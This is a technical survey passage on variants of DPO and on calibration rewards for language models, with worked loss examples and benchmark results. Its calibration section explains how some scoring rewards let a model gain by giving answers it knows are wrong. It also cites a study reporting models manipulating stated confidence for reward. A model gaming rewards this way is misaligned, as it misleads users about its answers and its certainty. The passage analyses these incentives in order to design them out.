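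DPO-Positive (DPOP), by Pal and colleagues, leaves a chosen response alone unless it becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Write u for the chosen response's log-ratio to the reference model. The loss is

−ln σ( m − βλ max(0, −u) ).

*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues set the coefficient λ to whole numbers from 5 to 500. For the earlier pair, with β = 0.1, a chosen log-ratio of −5 and a rejected log-ratio of −19, DPO's loss fell to 0.220. With λ = 5, DPOP's loss rises from 0.693 to 1.387, so DPOP penalises the change that DPO rewards.

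DPOP can still reward a fall in the chosen response's probability if the rejected response's probability falls far enough. With λ = 5 and a chosen log-ratio of −5, the loss is below its starting value once the rejected log-ratio is below −30. When a pair has a single label, training can minimise DPOP's loss for any finite λ by lowering only the rejected response's probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the same point about DPO's loss.

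When raters disagree, the penalty applies to whichever response wins each comparison, so it can also protect the minority's choice. In the four-response example with β = 1 and λ = 5, the best policy gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 for every η between 0.6 and about 0.86. DPOP, like the hinge loss, then gives the same policy for a narrow majority as for a large one. This happens because A and B start with 80% of the probability and cannot both rise far. Real responses start with almost no probability, so both can stay above their reference values while the margin still matches η.

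### Fixing the scale of both responses

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, set a target for each response's log-ratio. With u for the chosen log-ratio and v for the rejected one, the loss is

−ln σ(u − v) + (u − 1/(2β))² + (v + 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, the targets are 5 and −5. The "calibration" in the method's name refers to the scale of these log-ratios, which DPO treats as rewards, rather than to confidence in facts.

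The squared terms, like IPO's loss, are Brier scores up to a constant factor. The forecast being scored is the probability that a response will win its comparison, given by ½ + βu or ½ + βv. With η = 0.8, the squared terms alone are lowest when A has a log-ratio of 3 and B has −3. The logistic term moves these closer to zero, to about 2.9 and −2.9, so A becomes about 18 times as likely as under the reference model. The best log-ratios are different for each η, so Cal-DPO elicits the preference probability and also determines the absolute probabilities of the labelled responses.

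The targets are partly arbitrary. In DPO's derivation, the best policy's log-ratio is r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x), but Cal-DPO's definition leaves out ln Z(x). The two agree only if all the rewards are shifted so that Z(x) = 1, and comparisons contain no information about that shift. Because the rewards are unknown, Xiao and colleagues assign a reward of ½ to the chosen response and −½ to the rejected one.

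The anchor had the intended effect on the likelihoods. In a seven-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses' log-ratios fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K was 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the scores were 3.2, 10.5 and 21.7, in the same order.

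However, a plain hinge loss reached 33.7% on GSM8K, although it constrains absolute probabilities no more than DPO does. Much of the gain over DPO in mathematics may therefore come from something other than constraining those probabilities. The hinge loss scored only 12.5 on IFEval, so Cal-DPO's advantage there is harder to attribute to another cause.

Xiao and colleagues also compared several of these losses on summaries and dialogue. The table gives each method's average win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against the model before preference training and against the dataset's chosen responses.

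| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| DPOP | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5% | 69.1% |

The likelihood term that helped so much with mathematics made summaries worse. In Pang and colleagues' mathematics data, every chosen solution had a correct final answer and was worth imitating. A chosen summary is only the better of two, so a model that imitates it closely may have less room to improve on it.

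### Changing the divergence

The repairs so far add something to DPO's loss. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, instead change the KL penalty from which DPO derives its loss. Let t be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. An f-divergence is the sum

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(t_y),

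where f is a function with f(1) = 0. The KL divergence uses f(t) = t ln t. If we put another f into RLHF's penalty and repeat DPO's derivation, the loss becomes

−ln σ( β f′(t_w) − β f′(t_l) ),

where t_w and t_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. For KL, f′(t) = ln t + 1, the ones cancel, and the result is DPO.

The derivation works only if the best policy gives every response some probability. At the optimum, moving a little probability between two responses brings no gain, so r − βf′(t) is the same for both. If a response has no probability, this equality can fail, and we can no longer work out its reward from the policy. Pipano and colleagues prove that, for smooth f whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when the slope goes to minus infinity as t goes to zero. KL meets this condition. The χ² divergence, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², doesn't, because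 its slope at zero is only −1, so a bad enough response gets no probability.

A second condition concerns displacement. For KL, each term t ln t is negative when t is between 0 and 1, and lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.368. The sum over all responses cannot be negative, because when some responses lose probability, others must gain it, and their terms are positive. But if the sum includes only the labelled responses, nothing offsets the negative terms, and the policy can lower the penalty by making those responses less likely.

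Pipano and colleagues prove that this faulty objective leads to the same loss on pairs as the full one. They also prove that if some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward as the labelled ones, the faulty objective's best policy gives each labelled response at most c times its reference probability, where c is the point at which f is lowest (assuming c is no greater than 1). For KL, c = 1/e. This is only an upper bound, so the probabilities of labelled responses can fall much further.

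In the four-response example, let β = 1 and let C have the same reward as A, with D's reward lower. The faulty objective's best policy gives A a probability of 0.147 (0.4/e), B 0.037 and C the remaining 0.816. A is still four times as likely as B, so this policy is one of DPO's tied minimisers. If C's reward were higher by 1, A's probability would fall by another factor of e.

Pipano and colleagues therefore call f displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at t = 1 or above. This condition is necessary, but they acknowledge that they have not shown it is sufficient. With c = 1, the theorem shows only that labelled responses end at or below their reference probabilities, so they could still fall.

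### SquaredPO

Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(ln t)², which meets both conditions. Its slope is (ln t)/t, so the loss is

−ln σ( β (ln t_w)/t_w − β (ln t_l)/t_l ).

This is DPO with a separate penalty strength, β/t, for each response. If a chosen response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its penalty strength becomes ten times larger, which pushes its probability back up more strongly.

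SquaredPO's loss changes when both probabilities shrink by the same factor, but it still does not determine their values, because one pair gives only one equation for two unknown ratios. In the four-response example with β = 1, the loss is at its minimum if A stays at 0.4 and B halves to 0.2, and also if A halves to 0.2 and B falls to 0.146. Displacement is therefore still possible at the minimum, and in the second case the policy's odds of A over B are only 1.4 to 1.

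SquaredPO also needs much smaller changes than DPO to reach a given margin. Suppose β = 0.01, as in the experiments, and the chosen response's probability doesn't change. To reach a margin of 1.386, DPO must make the rejected response about 10^60 times less likely, while SquaredPO must make it only 38 times less likely. Some of SquaredPO's resistance to displacement may therefore come from changing the policy less overall.

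Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.99% lost more in the second under DPO, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO. The shares that lost probability in all four epochs were 99.63% and 4.21%. Chosen responses still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, though far less than under DPO. For a small Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the second-epoch shares were 93.72% under DPO and 25.56% under SquaredPO.

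The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries to the original model's. χPO, a method from earlier work, adds t ln t to the χ² function so that DPO's derivation works.

| Method | Lowest point of f | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

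The order after four epochs matches the theory's prediction. SquaredPO prevented damage, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's at any point. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, all three methods scored about the same after one epoch. Pipano and colleagues used standard settings for DPO and did not tune β for SquaredPO, which might do better with a smaller value.

### Rewarding honest confidence

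The second prediction is about calibration. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward has the same fault as the linear score for rain forecasts, because a model earns the most reward on average by always giving the most likely answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that a model trained this way should be overconfident.

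Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtract a Brier score from the reward:

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The best confidence is q = p, which leaves p², so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct.

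Suppose a model can give answer X, which has a 60% chance of being correct, answer Y, which has a 20% chance, or an answer it knows to be wrong. The table gives the expected reward under three schemes.

| Answer and stated confidence | Brier score alone | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| X, 100% | −0.40 | 0.20 | minus infinity |
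| Y, 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| Known to be wrong, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier score alone, the model does best by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive with the Brier score but not with the log score. Both rules are strictly proper, so strict properness is not enough to guarantee that the combined reward removes the incentive.

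Let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the losses for stating confidence p when the answer is right and when it is wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that a correct answer must also earn a reward of at least S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) for every p. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough. For the log score it is ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite reward is enough for every p. With a reward of 1 under the log score, the model does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

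The Brier reward also gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the ordinary expected reward but only 0.0075 to the expected Brier reward, p². A larger reward for correctness would restore some of this incentive without changing which confidence is best to report.

The reward can also be interpreted as a user's average score from acting on the stated confidence. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence reaches some threshold. The user then gains 1 minus the threshold if the answer is right and loses the threshold if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that RLCR's reward is twice this user's average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

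### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table compares the results on HotpotQA and on six other datasets. The classifier is a second model trained with a log loss to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
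|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the ordinary reward, ECE equalled the error rate on both sets of questions and AUROC was 0.50, as they would be for a model that is certain of every answer. On HotpotQA, RLCR corrected most of this and raised AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The classifier, which also used a proper score on correctness, did nearly as well there, so using a proper score seems to matter more than applying it through reinforcement learning.

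Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from the analysis of uncertainty that RLCR models write before stating a confidence. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

On mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary reward, and almost the same accuracy. Adding a short phase of supervised training before RLCR reduced ECE to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The models remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions and sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

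*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses another method to avoid deliberately wrong answers. The model answers first, and training then treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence, with a log score. The model cannot earn more by choosing a worse answer, so the score does not need a bound to prevent this. The method still limits how close a confidence can come to 0 or 1, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

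On trivia questions, this training reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. In the same comparison, Leng and colleagues' two remedies, which use a reward model's scores instead of correctness, both had ECEs above 0.32. The improvement in ECE transferred to medical exam questions, where it fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but not to CommonsenseQA, where it rose from 0.282 to 0.293. AUROC improved on both.

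### Limits of the Brier reward and later versions

A proper score determines the best confidence, but training also has to find it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples can learn only from confidence values the model already produces. If a model gives only 90% or 100% confidence on questions it gets right 40% of the time, its expected rewards are −0.09 and −0.20. It will learn to give 90% because it never samples 40%, which has a higher expected reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward and adds a measure of confidence taken from the reasoning process.

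*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models manipulate their stated confidence to gain reward on practical datasets. It also studies rewards in which the bonus for a correct answer varies with the stated confidence.

RLCR elicits the model's confidence in only one answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that its reward favours giving the single most likely answer. When the possible answers form a short list, a small change can elicit the whole distribution. The model samples an answer and earns c − p, where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gave to that answer. *Narrow Decision Models* shows that if the reward is treated as a constant when computing the gradient, the average update follows half the gradient of the Brier score.

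Suppose that of two options, A is correct 80% of the time and B 20%, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9. Choosing A earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 on average, and choosing B earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Probability therefore moves from A to B until A's probability is 0.8, where both average rewards are zero. Under the ordinary reward, A would earn 0.8 and B 0.2, and A's probability would rise towards 1.

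*SanSi* (2026) compares this reward with a supervised loss over three training runs. The reward gave a lower ECE in every run (0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for the supervised loss), and the two methods' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. *Narrow Decision Models* instead uses supervised training with a scoring rule, because this has the same optimum as the reward without the sampling noise. The success of calibration-aware fine-tuning also suggests that reinforcement learning isn't necessary when the correct answers are known.

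### What each change improved

| Change | Chosen responses | Answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | Rose, or stayed likelier than under DPO | Much better in mathematics, mixed elsewhere | Not tested |
| Cal-DPO | Rose | Better on most tests | Not tested |
| SquaredPO | Fell much less | Resisted over-optimisation, little other gain | Not tested |
| RLCR | Not tested | Similar accuracy | ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA |
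| Rewarding Doubt | Answers fixed during training | Same accuracy | ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 on trivia |

Both predictions held where researchers tested them. The evidence about calibration is stronger, because researchers compared RLCR with the ordinary reward using the same model, data and algorithm, and a classifier with a different proper score gave a similar result. However, this evidence comes from reinforcement learning on correctness and from a finished chat model, and includes no direct comparison with DPO. The evidence about displacement is less specific, because SquaredPO reduced displacement without fixing absolute probabilities, and the likelihood terms also changed what the model was imitating.

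None of the changes to the preference loss determines how probability is divided among the unlabelled responses. Cal-DPO can set the exact probabilities of two responses, but the probabilities of the others still depend on how the model generalises. These changes also do not address the problem that Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to solve, where the model cannot express the true rewards.

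The proper-score rewards require a label for whether each answer is correct, which most preference data lack. Trivia and mathematics problems can supply one. When the answers are two sensible suggestions for dinner, the only probability to elicit is how often people prefer one to the other, and DPO's loss already elicits that.
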